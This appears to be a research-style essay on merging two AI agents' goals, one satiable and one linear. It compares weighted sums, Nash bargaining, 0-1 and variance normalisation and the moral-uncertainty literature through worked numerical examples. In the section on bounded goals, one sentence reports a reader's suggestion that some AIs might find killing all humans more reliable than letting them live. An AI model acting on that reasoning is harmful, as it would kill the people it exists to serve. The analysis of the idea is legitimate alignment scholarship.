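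Some conflicts grow with the resources available. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on certain environmentalist or suffering-focused views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible universe as an "eternal nature preserve". Suppose B holds such a view, B's utility is the fraction of all resources that nobody touches, and w = 10,000. Preserving everything adds 10,000 to the sum but deprives L of all R units. While R is below 10,000, the merged agent preserves everything. Once R passes 10,000, it preserves nothing, even though the weight and both parties' preferences are the same as before.

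Goals can also overlap. Bostrom and colleagues point out that bioengineered meat substitutes should remove the planner's conflict between meat-eating and animal welfare. In the running example, some uses of resources might serve both parties, such as building paperclip factories that also restore the planet. If a unit used this way gives L as much utility as any other use would, helping B doesn't reduce L's utility. The merged agent then uses all million units this way, and B's utility reaches 0.999999.

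But the overlap has to be nearly perfect. If the planet-friendly factories make 0.1 percent fewer paperclips per unit than ordinary ones, the merged agent with w = 100 uses them for only about 315 units. If they make half as many, it uses them for about 13. An overlap between the goals can help B a lot, but L still determines how the merged agent uses most of its resources.

### Bounded goals that do not saturate

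The result for divisible resources depends on the available resources being enough to bring B close to its ceiling. The outcome can be quite different if B is harder to satisfy, which corresponds to a larger s. With w = 100, B gets 9 units if s is 1. If s is 25, B gets 25 units, but they bring it only halfway to its ceiling. If s is 100, B gets nothing, because each unit does so little for B that the merged agent always gives it to L.

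When s is a billion, B behaves almost like a linear agent, because its marginal utility falls by only 0.2 percent from the first of the million units to the last. L gets everything if w is below a billion, and B gets everything if w is above about 1.002 billion. The merged agent splits the resources only if w falls in the narrow range between. This is nearly the same problem as with the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, and B's ceiling no longer puts it at a special disadvantage. With s = 1, by contrast, the merged agent splits the resources for any w between 1 and about a trillion.

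A goal can also fail to saturate because its ceiling applies to the whole universe, as in the views that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss. Suppose B's curve has s = 1, but B also counts a billion units' worth of flourishing planets that already exist beyond the merged agent's reach. B's marginal utility again falls by only 0.2 percent over the next million units, and the merged agent gives nearly everything to one party or the other. But B starts so close to its ceiling that w must exceed 10¹⁸ before B gets anything.

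Tarsney and Thomas (2022) prove a related result about moral views on population in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. Average utilitarianism, for example, judges a world by the average welfare of everyone in it. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people who each have a welfare of 1.5. Average utilitarianism favours raising the existing people to 2, however many new people we could create.

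But suppose the world also contains a large background population with a welfare of 1, whom our choice doesn't affect. If the second option would create 40 billion people, the formula that Tarsney and Thomas derive implies that average utilitarianism favours creating them when the background population is larger than 30 billion. As the background grows, average utilitarianism comes closer to ranking options as if each new person contributed a fixed amount, equal to their welfare minus the background average. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the same happens with "variable value" views, on which additional lives count for less and less, up to a limit.

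They also argue that the real background population, which includes past people, animals and perhaps distant aliens, is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population. An AI system with one of these views might therefore seem satiable but want every galaxy it could get. If it merged with L, the merged agent would in effect have two linear goals.

An agent with a bounded goal can also use endless resources to make success more certain. A flourishing planet might still be attacked, and each additional unit of resources used for defence could make its survival slightly more likely. In the comments on *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, one reader argues that this may make agents with diminishing returns less cooperative than they seem. Some AIs might find killing all humans now more reliable than letting them live, since humans might one day build a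 devastating weapon.

On its own, B would spend all million units on defence, since it has no other use for them. Suppose x/(x + 1) is the probability that the planet survives when x units defend it. With w = 100, the merged agent spends only 9 units and accepts a one in ten chance of losing the planet, even though it has 999,991 other units. Reducing that chance to one in a hundred would take another 90 units but add only 9 to B's term in the sum. The planet's safety therefore depends on how much the merged agent values it, not on how many units the agent has.

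If the danger grows with R, growth can harm B. A larger civilisation might, for example, contain more people capable of building a weapon that could destroy the planet. Suppose s is always one thousandth of R, and w is still 100. When R is 1,000, the merged agent spends 9 units on defence and the planet has a 90 percent chance of survival. When R is 25,000, it spends 25 units, but the chance falls to 50 percent. When R reaches 100,000, each unit of defence adds so little protection that the merged agent spends nothing on it.

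## Does Nash bargaining protect the satiable party?

With a fixed weight, the merged agent gives B the same few units however much there is to divide. The parties could instead bargain over the outcome, which would then determine the weight. Under John Nash's standard theory of bargaining, B gets 99.9 percent of its maximum utility in the running example, and its allocation grows with R. But its share of the resources still shrinks towards zero.

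### Nash's axioms and the product rule

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. They are rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and they know each other's preferences. If they fail to agree, each gets what the disagreement point specifies. Nash lists conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and shows that only one agreement meets them, without modeling the offers and counteroffers.

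Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, state four conditions. Pareto optimality puts the agreement on the Pareto frontier. Under symmetry, parties whom nothing in the problem distinguishes get the same utility. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing options the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their choice. Invariance means that rescaling either party's utilities doesn't change the agreement either. The only rule that meets all four is to maximise

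(u_B − d_B) × (u_L − d_L),

where d_B and d_L are the parties' utilities at the disagreement point.

Nash's own example is a barter between Bill and Jack. In the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utility scales Nash chose for them, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56. A merged agent that added the utilities would leave the ball with Bill, because it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten changes the products to 600 and 560, so Nash's rule still gives Jack the ball. The rule needs no exchange rate between the two scales.

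The proof uses the same freedom to rescale, choosing units in which the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of exactly 1. No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that usually produced (1, 1) and occasionally produced the other agreement would have a product above 1. The available agreements therefore all fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which gains still never total more than 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1) from this larger set. Removing the added options can't change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the agreement in the original problem.

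Nash bargaining, unlike a weighted sum, also guarantees each party at least half of the largest gain it could have obtained from any deal the other would accept. In the proof's rescaled units, the agreement gives each party a gain of 1, and neither could gain more than 2 unless the other ended up below its disagreement utility.

In the earlier conflict over Earth, the merged agent with w = 100 dismantled the planet once its matter was worth more than 100 units to L. Under Nash's rule, if neither party gets anything without a deal, Earth is certain to survive when its matter accounts for at most half of the million units. If its matter accounts for all of them, a fair coin toss decides whether Earth survives.

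The forum post *Gains from trade* proposes a different way of merging utility functions and objects that Nash's product of utilities "makes no intrinsic sense at all". The four conditions justify the product for anyone who accepts them, but other rules are based on principles too. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two good outcomes, one worth 4 and 1 to the players and the other worth 2 and 2. Maximising the total selects the first outcome, and maximising the lower payoff selects the second. Maximising the product selects a coin toss between them, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Separately trained systems that follow different rules may fail to coordinate at all.

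### What B gets in the running example

Suppose B and L both get nothing unless they agree, so the disagreement point is zero for each. They then maximise

x/(x + s) × (R − x).

Moving a small amount from L to B raises B's utility by some percentage and lowers L's by some percentage, and the product is largest where the two percentages are equal. For a move of one small unit, the proportional changes are s/(x(x + s)) for B and 1/(R − x) for L. Setting these equal gives x² + 2sx = sR, and therefore

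x = −s + √(s² + sR).

With s = 1, the results are as follows.

| Total units (R) | Units to B | B's share | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 23% | 0.70 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 9.0% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 0.99% | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 999,999 | 0.0001% | 0.999999 |

B's allocation now grows as the square root of R. When R becomes a hundred times larger, B gets about ten times as many units, but its share of the total falls to about a tenth of what it was. With a million units, B gets 99.9 percent of its maximum utility, and L gets 99.9 percent of what it would have if it owned everything.

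The outcome is very different if B has the same formula but doesn't saturate. When s is a billion, Nash bargaining gives B 499,875 of the million units, while a weighted sum would almost always give nearly everything to one side. Nash bargaining also works when the frontier is flat, since it splits the resources equally between two linear parties who would get nothing without a deal.

### The elasticity rule

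Behind both results is a rule that holds for any smooth, concave utility function u for B with u(0) = 0, as long as L is linear and the disagreement point is zero. The product is largest where u′(x)/u(x) = 1/(R − x). Multiplying both sides by x gives

x/(R − x) = x · u′(x)/u(x).

The left side is the ratio of B's resources to L's. The right side is the elasticity of B's utility, roughly the percentage by which it rises when B's resources rise by 1 percent. For B's usual curve, the elasticity is s/(x + s). At 999 units it is 0.001, so B gets one unit for every thousand that go to L. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) proves a related result. Against any opponent, a replacement bargainer gets a better deal than the original exactly when its utility is more elastic at the point where the original settled.

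This explains why a bounded goal can't keep a fixed share. Suppose B's utility is increasing, concave and bounded, and look at the second half of its allocation, from x/2 to x. Because the curve flattens, its slope throughout that stretch is at least u′(x), so

u(x) − u(x/2) ≥ (x/2) · u′(x).

As x grows, u(x) and u(x/2) both approach the same ceiling and the gap between them closes. So x · u′(x) falls to zero while u(x) does not, and the elasticity falls to zero as well. B's share must shrink with it. (If B's allocation stopped growing at some point, its share of an ever larger R would shrink anyway.)

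The same equation shows that B's utility approaches its ceiling as R grows. u′(x)/u(x) must equal 1/(R − x), which would fall toward zero if B's allocation x stayed small. So x must increase until B's utility curve is nearly flat.

If B's utility has no ceiling, its share may not shrink as R grows. When B's utility is x^a, with a between 0 and 1, the elasticity is a at every point, and B keeps the fixed share a/(1 + a) however large R becomes. With logarithmic utility, the share shrinks, but very slowly. The table compares several utility functions when R is a million.

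| B's utility function | Units to B | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| x | 500,000 | 50% |
| √x | 333,333 | 33% |
| ln(1 + x) | about 81,000 | 8.1% |
| x/(x + 1) | 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 13.8 | 0.0014% |
| x up to a hard cap at 1 | 1 | 0.0001% |

With a trillion units, the logarithmic party would still get about 3.9 percent, while the party with the usual curve would get 0.0001 percent. Diminishing returns therefore reduce B's share somewhat, but a utility ceiling within reach reduces it to almost nothing. Even so, the last three parties in the table all get at least 99.9 percent of their maximum utility.

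### The implied weight

The slope of the Pareto frontier at the Nash agreement gives the weight with which a sum would have selected the same outcome. In the running example, a weighted sum stops giving B units when w · u′(x) = 1, so w must be 1/u′(x), or (x + s)²/s. Putting in the Nash allocation gives

w = R + s,

which is 1,000,001 when R is a million. If R is a trillion, w is a trillion and one. Nash bargaining therefore raises the weight in step with the resources, which is why B's allocation grows.

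With this weight, the two parties' terms contribute equally to the sum. B's term is 1,000,001 × 0.999, or about 999,001, and L's is also 999,001. At the margin, L's goal still dominates almost completely. If R grows by one unit and the parties bargain again, B gets about a two-thousandth of that unit. If they have already built a successor with w fixed at 1,000,001, B gets none of it.

Suppose the successor's million units become two million. A fresh bargain would give B about 1,413 units, but the successor leaves it at 999. B's utility is 0.9990 instead of 0.9993, so it loses very little. If the million units shrink to 10,000, the fixed weight is better for B. The successor still gives it 999 units, while a fresh bargain would give it 99. (What the parties should agree to when they don't yet know R is a separate problem.)

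A weight this large also protects B in conflicts over indivisible things. In the earlier example, leaving the Sun whole reduced L's utility by 10,000 units. An agent with w = 1,000,001 would leave it whole even if the loss were a hundred times as large. The protection weakens if the agent grows while the weight stays the same. Once a decision affects more than 1,000,001 units of L's utility, B's goal can no longer determine the outcome.

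### Unequal bargaining power

Nash's symmetry condition treats the parties as equally skilled bargainers. Dropping it leads to a version in which each gain is raised to a power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use it to model a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the bargainers, and each one's exponent is the person's confidence in it. For B and L, with an exponent of p for B, the parties maximise

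u_B^p × u_L^(1−p).

The elasticity rule then has an extra factor:

x/(R − x) = p/(1 − p) × x · u′(x)/u(x).

If p is 0.99, B has 99 times as much bargaining power as L. A linear party with that advantage over another linear party would get 990,000 of the million units, but B gets 9,900, for a utility of 0.9999. If p is 0.01, the power ratio is reversed, and B gets 100 units, for a utility of 0.99. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.99 multiplies B's allocation by 99, but raises its utility by only about 0.01 and reduces L's resources by less than 1 percent.

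For any fixed p below 1, B's allocation still grows only as the square root of R. Bargaining power multiplies the elasticity by a constant, so the product still shrinks to zero. B would need a p of about 0.9999 to hold 10 percent of the million units, and a p far closer to 1 to hold 10 percent of a trillion.

### Bargaining in the shadow of war

A disagreement point of zero assumes that neither party can take anything without the other's consent. Two powerful agents would more likely fight. Suppose each has a one-half chance of winning a war, the winner takes all million units, and the war destroys nothing. The expected utility of war is then 0.5 for B and 500,000 for L.

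The parties now maximise

(x/(x + 1) − 0.5) × (500,000 − x),

which again gives B about 999 units. B's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.999, and L's rises from 500,000 to about 999,000. Compared with a zero disagreement point, war halves the gain that each party gets from the agreement. The proportions between the gains hardly change, so the agreement hardly changes either.

B accepts because having a million units is hardly better for it than having a thousand, while losing the war would leave it with nothing. A half chance of everything is worth only as much to B as one unit for certain. L accepts because it cares about the expected number of units, and the deal nearly doubles that number. Any deal that gives B between 1 and 500,000 units would make both better off than fighting, even though the war destroys nothing. Two linear parties would each demand at least 500,000 units, so peace could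 make both better off only if war destroyed something.

*Gains from trade* argues that Nash's solution ignores power, using the case of a galactic republic that meets a slug with, at most, one leaf. The objection has some force if both parties start from zero, because that assumption gives the slug a veto over the galaxy. But the odds of victory can enter through the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt emphasise its importance, since a party that stands to gain little from an agreement has a stronger bargaining position. If B wins the war with probability q, its allocation is

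x = −1 + √(1 + q(R + 1)/(1 − q)).

| B's chance of winning | Units to B | B's utility: war → deal | L's utility: war → deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31 | 0.001 → 0.968 | 999,000 → 999,969 |
| 10% | 332 | 0.1 → 0.997 | 900,000 → 999,668 |
| 50% | 999 | 0.5 → 0.999 | 500,000 → 999,001 |
| 90% | 2,999 | 0.9 → 0.9997 | 100,000 → 997,001 |

B's allocation depends on its power, but a satiable party needs very little power. If B's chance of winning were one in a million, it would still get about 0.41 units and a utility of 0.29. But L would gain only about 0.6 units from that deal, so negotiating would have to use almost no resources for the deal to be worthwhile. If B had no chance of winning, L would have no reason to offer it anything, and Nash's rule would give B nothing.

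The bargain shifts slightly in B's favour if war would be more destructive. If fighting destroyed half the resources, L's expected utility from war would fall to 250,000, while B's would stay near 0.5, because half a million units would satisfy it as well as a million. B would then get about 1,224 units. This gives B a reason to threaten a ruinous war. Nash proposed in 1953 that bargainers would choose their threats to improve their positions, and Treutlein shows that the resulting deal can be worse for a party than never having cooperated. In the running example, B can't gain much from such threats. Even if the winner of a 50-50 war would be left with only 1,000 units, B would get about 1,412.

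### Risk aversion in bargaining

B's modest allocation is an instance of a general theorem. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, when the agreement itself involves no risk, Nash's solution gives a bargainer a better deal if its opponent becomes more risk-averse, meaning that the opponent's utility function is replaced with a concave transformation of the original. B becomes more risk-averse when its utility changes from linear to ln(1 + x), and again when it changes to x/(x + 1). With a disagreement point of zero, its allocation falls from 500,000 units to about 81,000 and then to 999.

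Attitudes to risk matter even when the parties are simply dividing a million units. The usual explanation is that the negotiations might break down. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that the party less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite his account among the justifications for Nash's solution. If the parties are considering an equal split and each would like another 10 units, L would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 50,000 that the talks collapse. B would accept only about 1 in 25 billion, because the extra units would do almost nothing for it, so B gives way. The concessions end when B has about 999 units, because both parties would then accept a risk of about 1 in 100,000 for another 10.

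B can receive fewer units without being worse off. If s falls from 1 to 0.01, B becomes more risk-averse and its allocation falls from 999 units to about 100, but its utility rises from 0.999 to 0.9999 because it now needs so little. The theorem is about how well the opponent does, and in this case the opponent gains about 900 units that B hardly values.

Volij and Winter are not satisfied with the explanation based on breakdown, because the probability of a breakdown doesn't appear in Nash's model. They replace expected utility with Menahem Yaari's theory, in which a person may be averse to risk even though each additional dollar is worth the same to them. If both bargainers are risk-averse in this sense, greater risk aversion doesn't change their Nash agreement. But satiable agents don't fit that theory, because additional units are worth less and less to them.

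Rausser and Simon show that the theorem depends heavily on how a party values bad outcomes. For any cutoff just above the worst outcome, one bargainer can be more risk-averse than another about everything above the cutoff, yet get a better deal from every opponent. A bargainer does worse because of aversion to gambles that might end in breakdown or a very poor agreement. Suppose B values every unit equally up to 100,000 and has no use for more. B gets all 100,000 units, which is more than a party with logarithmic utility would get, even though that party always wants more.

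### When the agreement is risky

The theorem can fail if the agreement involves a gamble. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider deals that might leave a party worse off than if it had refused. The more risk-averse that party is, the better the terms it needs before it will agree.

For example, suppose B has 9 units that it can keep if it refuses to merge, while L has nothing without the merger. If B contributes them to a joint project, the two will have a million units to divide, but there may be a 5 percent chance that the project fails and leaves them both with nothing. The table shows how many units B gets if the project succeeds. A smaller s makes B more risk-averse.

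| B's curve | No risk of failure | 5 percent risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | 3,315 | 3,795 |
| s = 1 | 3,161 | 4,358 |
| s = 0.1 | 3,017 | no agreement |

Without the risk, a more risk-averse B gets less, as the theorem predicts. With the risk, B gets more when s is 1 than when s is 2, because L has to compensate B for risking what it already has. When s is 0.1, B's 9 units already give it a utility of about 0.989. Even an unlimited allocation would give B an expected utility of only 0.95, so B rejects every offer.

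The disagreement point can be risky too, as war is. *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes* (Zilcha, Zhou and Safra, 1990) shows that greater risk aversion can also hurt the opponent when both the agreement and the alternative are gambles. *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty* (Li, Sun and colleagues) separates two effects. Greater risk aversion weakens a party's bargaining position, which helps the opponent. It also changes the surplus to be divided, shrinking it by making a risky agreement less valuable to that party and enlarging it by making a risky alternative less valuable.

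If the agreement is safe and the alternative is a gamble, both effects favour the opponent. Li and colleagues prove this for bargainers whose utility functions belong to the same family. B's and L's do not, but the war example follows the same pattern. When each side has an even chance of winning, B settles for 500,000 units if its utility is linear, about 91,000 if it is logarithmic, and 999 with its usual utility function.

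B's aversion to risk therefore helps L most when the merger replaces a war with a fixed division. If the merger might fail and destroy what B already has, B's aversion to risk can instead get B better terms or make B refuse to merge.

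## Can the weights be set so that the satiable goal keeps its influence?

With a million units to divide, Nash bargaining amounts to putting a weight of about one million on B's utility, and B still gets only a thousandth of the resources. The parties could agree on a larger weight, and in the running example they could choose one that gives B any share they like, but the weight needed depends heavily on the amount to divide and on the shape of B's utility curve.

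### The weight that a fixed share requires

A weighted sum gives B √(ws) − s units, so a limit on w also limits B's allocation. If w is at most 1,000,000, B never gets more than 999 units, however much the merged agent owns.

To hold a fixed share f of the resources, B needs fR units. Setting √(ws) − s equal to fR gives

w = (fR + s)²/s.

For the satiable goal to get half of a million units, w has to be about 2.5 × 10¹¹. The required weight grows roughly with the square of R, so a thousandfold increase in resources requires about a millionfold increase in the weight.

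| Total units (R) | Weight for a 1% share | Weight for a 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 121 | 251,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |

A weight chosen to suit one value of R won't suit any other. With w = 2.5 × 10¹¹, an agent gives its first 500,000 units to B and the rest to L. If R grows from a million units to a billion, B's share falls from half to 0.05 percent.

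Such a large weight also affects decisions that have nothing to do with shares. The same agent would give up a million units of L's to raise B's utility by four millionths. If B's utility is the probability that its planet survives, the agent would sacrifice everything L could have had to make the planet 0.0004 percentage points safer. (Even this weight doesn't protect B from every gamble, because L's possible winnings have no upper limit.)

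Other curves need even larger weights. If B's utility is 1 − e^(−x), giving B half of a million units requires a weight of e^500,000, a number with more than 217,000 digits. If B's utility rises to a hard cap at one unit, no weight is large enough, because further units add zero to B's utility and w times zero is still zero.

### Scaling each utility from 0 to 1

The parties could rescale both utility functions to a common unit before adding them, instead of picking a weight directly. A rule for doing this is called a normalisation, and the best-known one scales each function from 0 to 1. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2007) defines a version for bargainers. Each party's utility is set to 0 at the disagreement point and to 1 at the best deal for that party that the other would accept, and the parties choose the deal with the highest total.

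If B and L both get nothing without a deal, each does best by getting all million units, which are worth 0.999999 to B and 1,000,000 to L. Dividing each utility by its maximum is equivalent to setting w to R + s, or 1,000,001. Nash bargaining implies the same weight, so B gets 999 units again under either method.

A third rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from 1975, gives the same answer. It assigns both parties the same fraction of the largest gain each could have made. With 999 units, B has 99.9 percent of its best feasible utility, and so does L.

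The three rules agree because of the curve we chose for B. After rescaling, the Pareto frontier in the running example is symmetric. When either party is at 0.9 of its maximum, the other is at 0.999991 of its own. Swapping the parties would leave the problem unchanged, so any rule that treats them alike, ignores their original scales and picks a single point on the frontier must pick the point where their rescaled utilities are equal. The problem is still symmetric if the alternative to a deal is war, so Pivato's rule matches Nash bargaining whatever B's chance of winning.

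With a different utility curve for B, the rules give B different amounts. If B's utility is 1 − e^(−x), B gets about 13.8 units under 0-1 scaling and 11.4 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. The difference hardly matters to B, whose utility is above 0.9999 either way. If B's utility is ln(1 + x), B gets about 72,400 units under 0-1 scaling and 141,500 under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

Defenders of Kalai-Smorodinsky consider it fairer than Nash's rule because, under it, a party whose best possible outcome improves never ends up worse off, other things being equal. Treutlein disagrees with this idea of fairness and points out a problem when several parties share a goal. If three parties divide one unit of surplus and two of them have the same utility function, Kalai-Smorodinsky gives half to the shared goal and half to the third party's goal, as though the first two were one party.

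Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the usual reasons for putting utilities on a common scale. A common scale gives each party an equal say and prevents a party from gaining by exaggerating the size of its utilities. Without one, whoever reported the largest numbers would get everything. But a party can still gain by misreporting the shape of its utility function. Under 0-1 scaling, B would get about 9,900 units instead of 999 if it could convince L that its s was 100 rather than 1.

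### Equal variance and other measures of spread

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses a similar problem, in which a person is unsure which moral theory is true and can't compare the theories' scales. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. Andrew Sepielli called this arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the distance from the average option to the best. Sen had raised a similar objection to 0-1 scaling in social choice.

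MacAskill and colleagues agree with the critics, and argue that Lockhart's rule also fails to give theories an equal say. In their example, Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer. She has 99 percent confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion people living in agony, and 1 percent in a theory that forbids all lies. Under Lockhart's rule, a lie is as bad on the second theory as that outcome is on the first, so Sophie shouldn't lie even if her confidence in the second theory is only 0.000001 percent.

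One proposal is to give every theory's scores the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. One argument for this is geometric. If there are two options, a theory's scores can be plotted as a point on a plane. Theories that are indifferent between the options lie on the diagonal and have no influence. The further a theory lies from the diagonal, the more influence it has, and this distance depends only on the standard deviation of its scores (the square root of the variance). Giving all theories the same variance therefore puts them at the same distance from the diagonal.

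To apply this to B and L, suppose every division of the million units counts equally. L's utility then has a standard deviation of about 288,675. B's is only about 0.001, because B is close to its ceiling in almost every division. Equalising the standard deviations gives B a weight of about 2.9 × 10⁸, and B gets about 16,990 units, or 1.7 percent. B does better than under 0-1 scaling because the rule magnifies the tiny differences in B's utility between divisions that nearly satisfy B.

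The next table compares this with other measures of spread. It also shows B's share if the parties divide a trillion units and recalculate the weight.

| What the rule equalises | Weight (R = 1 million) | Units to B | B's share | B's share (R = 1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average minus worst | 500,007 | 706 | 0.07% | 0.00007% |
| Best minus worst | 1,000,001 | 999 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Variance | 2.9 × 10⁸ | 16,990 | 1.7% | 0.05% |
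| Best minus average | 3.9 × 10¹⁰ | about 197,500 | 20% | 14% |

The last rule comes closest to preserving B's share, because the average division already leaves B within about 0.00001 of its best outcome and the rule scales that gap up to count as much as 500,000 units do for L. MacAskill and colleagues reject the rule because it favours theories on which most options are nearly as good as the best and a few are far worse. B's utility function has this form.

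Equal variance also depends on which options count, and how much each one counts. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which two theories score four options with the same variance, 54. If one option turns out to be two identical options, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, although nothing of moral importance has changed. They propose assigning each option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size, but the parties would then have to agree on the sizes.

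In the running example, equal-variance weights give B 16,990 units if every division counts equally. B gets about 1,280 if every order of magnitude from one unit to a million counts equally, and about 540 if only divisions that give B 10,000 units or less count. If the only options are giving everything to B and giving everything to L, equal variance amounts to 0-1 scaling, and B gets 999.

### When the range of outcomes has no limit

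So far, 0-1 scaling has covered only the outcomes the parties can bring about. The parties might instead scale their utilities over every conceivable outcome. B's maximum would hardly change, but L's would rise with the largest amount of resources imaginable.

Suppose the parties still have a million units to divide, but set L's maximum at the value of 100 million units. The weight on B's goal rises to about 100 million, and B gets 9,999 units. If they set L's maximum at the value of a trillion units, B gets 999,999 of the million units and L gets one. If L's maximum has no limit, any finite gain to L is a vanishing fraction of its range, so L's goal has no weight and B, whose goal is satiable, gets everything.

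Formal defences of 0-1 scaling avoid this case by assuming bounded utility functions. In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) derives the rule from axioms for combining people's preferences and assumes boundedness from the start. His derivation extends a 1999 result by Dhillon and Mertens. Scaling to equal variance can handle many unbounded functions, as MacAskill and colleagues point out, but only if extreme outcomes have little enough weight that the variance is finite.

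Moorhouse and MacAskill use the history of astronomy to argue against scales that depend on the best or worst feasible future. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under 0-1 scaling, someone unsure between a bounded and an unbounded moral view would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about the same familiar options, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd.

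Their example of a person split equally between one unbounded moral view and two bounded ones shows how much the choice of scale can matter. All three views are versions of utilitarianism that assign 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future. "Common-sense utopia" is a solar system with a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time.

| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
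|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

On this scale, the average value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. (Moorhouse and MacAskill give 54 percent in their text, slightly more than their table implies.) The person should therefore prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a gamble with even chances of the best feasible future and extinction. On the unbounded view alone, the person should prefer the gamble even if the chance of the best future were only 1 in 1,000.

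Moorhouse and MacAskill then compare two policies. The safe one has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 percent chance each of the best future and extinction. The ambitious one has a 70 percent chance of the best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. If the three views are scaled so that the distance from extinction to the best future is the same on each, the safe policy scores much higher. The ambitious one scores far below extinction, because on the third view dystopia is 10,000 times as bad as the best future is good. If the views are instead scaled to have equal variance, the safe policy scores only slightly higher.

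Their third method compares the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above seem to agree about how bad suffering is, so we can match their scales at the worst future. The two bounded views seem to agree about good futures, so we can match their scales at the upper bound. Applying this method to the table multiplies all the unbounded view's values by 10,000. If we treat dystopia as the worst feasible future, the ambitious policy then scores about 1,670 and the safe one about 170, even though neither the views nor the person's confidence in them has changed.

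### Rescaling for each new decision

Every rule so far produces a single fixed weight, and with any fixed weight the merged agent gives every further unit to L. To keep B's influence over new resources, the agent would have to recalculate the weight as its resources grow.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a version of this idea. A "broad" scale covers all conceivable options, while a "narrow" one covers only the options in the decision at hand. They tentatively prefer narrow scales, partly because nobody could survey every conceivable option.

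Suppose the merged agent receives its resources in batches of a million, scales both utilities from 0 to 1 over the possible divisions of each batch, and never reallocates earlier batches.

| Batch | Units to B | B's share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| First | 999 | 0.1% |
| Second | about 30,600 | 3.1% |
| Third | about 149,000 | 15% |
| Fourth | about 281,000 | 28% |

This agent keeps giving B a larger share of each batch it acquires, and that share eventually approaches half. As B nears its ceiling, the rest of its curve becomes almost straight, and the rescaling magnifies that part until B looks like a second linear party.

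However, the result depends on how the resources arrive. B gets about 462,000 of the four million units if they come in four batches, but only 1,999 if they come all at once. Splitting every decision into small parts would therefore favor B, and combining them would favor L. The rate at which the agent trades off the two utilities also changes between batches. For the same gain to B, it gives up about 200,000 times as many of L's units in the fourth batch as in the first. As with Alice and Bob's separate decisions, the agent can miss deals that would benefit both parties when its rates change.

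Narrow scales are also sensitive to options that nobody would choose. Suppose B would receive 999 of the first million units, and a law then prevents B from getting more than 10,000. The law reduces B's share to 99 units, even though B was already well below the limit. This happens because narrow scales measure each utility from its worst available outcome to its best. The law raises L's worst available outcome from 0 to 990,000 units, which lowers the weight to about 10,000. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this kind of defect and think it would be reasonable to reject narrow scales because of it.

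### Which scale would both parties accept?

A person who is unsure about morality can adopt whichever scale seems fairest, but merging agents need each other's consent, and an even-handed scale can leave one of them worse off than if it had refused. Treutlein gives an example with two parties whose utilities have equal variance. Without a deal, each gets 0. The first party can take an action that lowers its own utility by 1 and raises the second party's by 3, and the second has nothing worthwhile to offer in return. Maximising the normalised sum requires the first party to take this action, so it has no reason to agree to that rule.

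*Gains from trade* similarly argues that a powerful party would not accept any scale that ignored its power. The post says that a research project on merging moral theories found problems with every weighting, and that the "very silly" 0-1 scale had the most good properties. To account for power, the post proposes setting each party's 0 at what it has without a deal and its 1 at what it would have if it also controlled the other party's decisions. The parties then maximise the sum, even if one of them loses by it.

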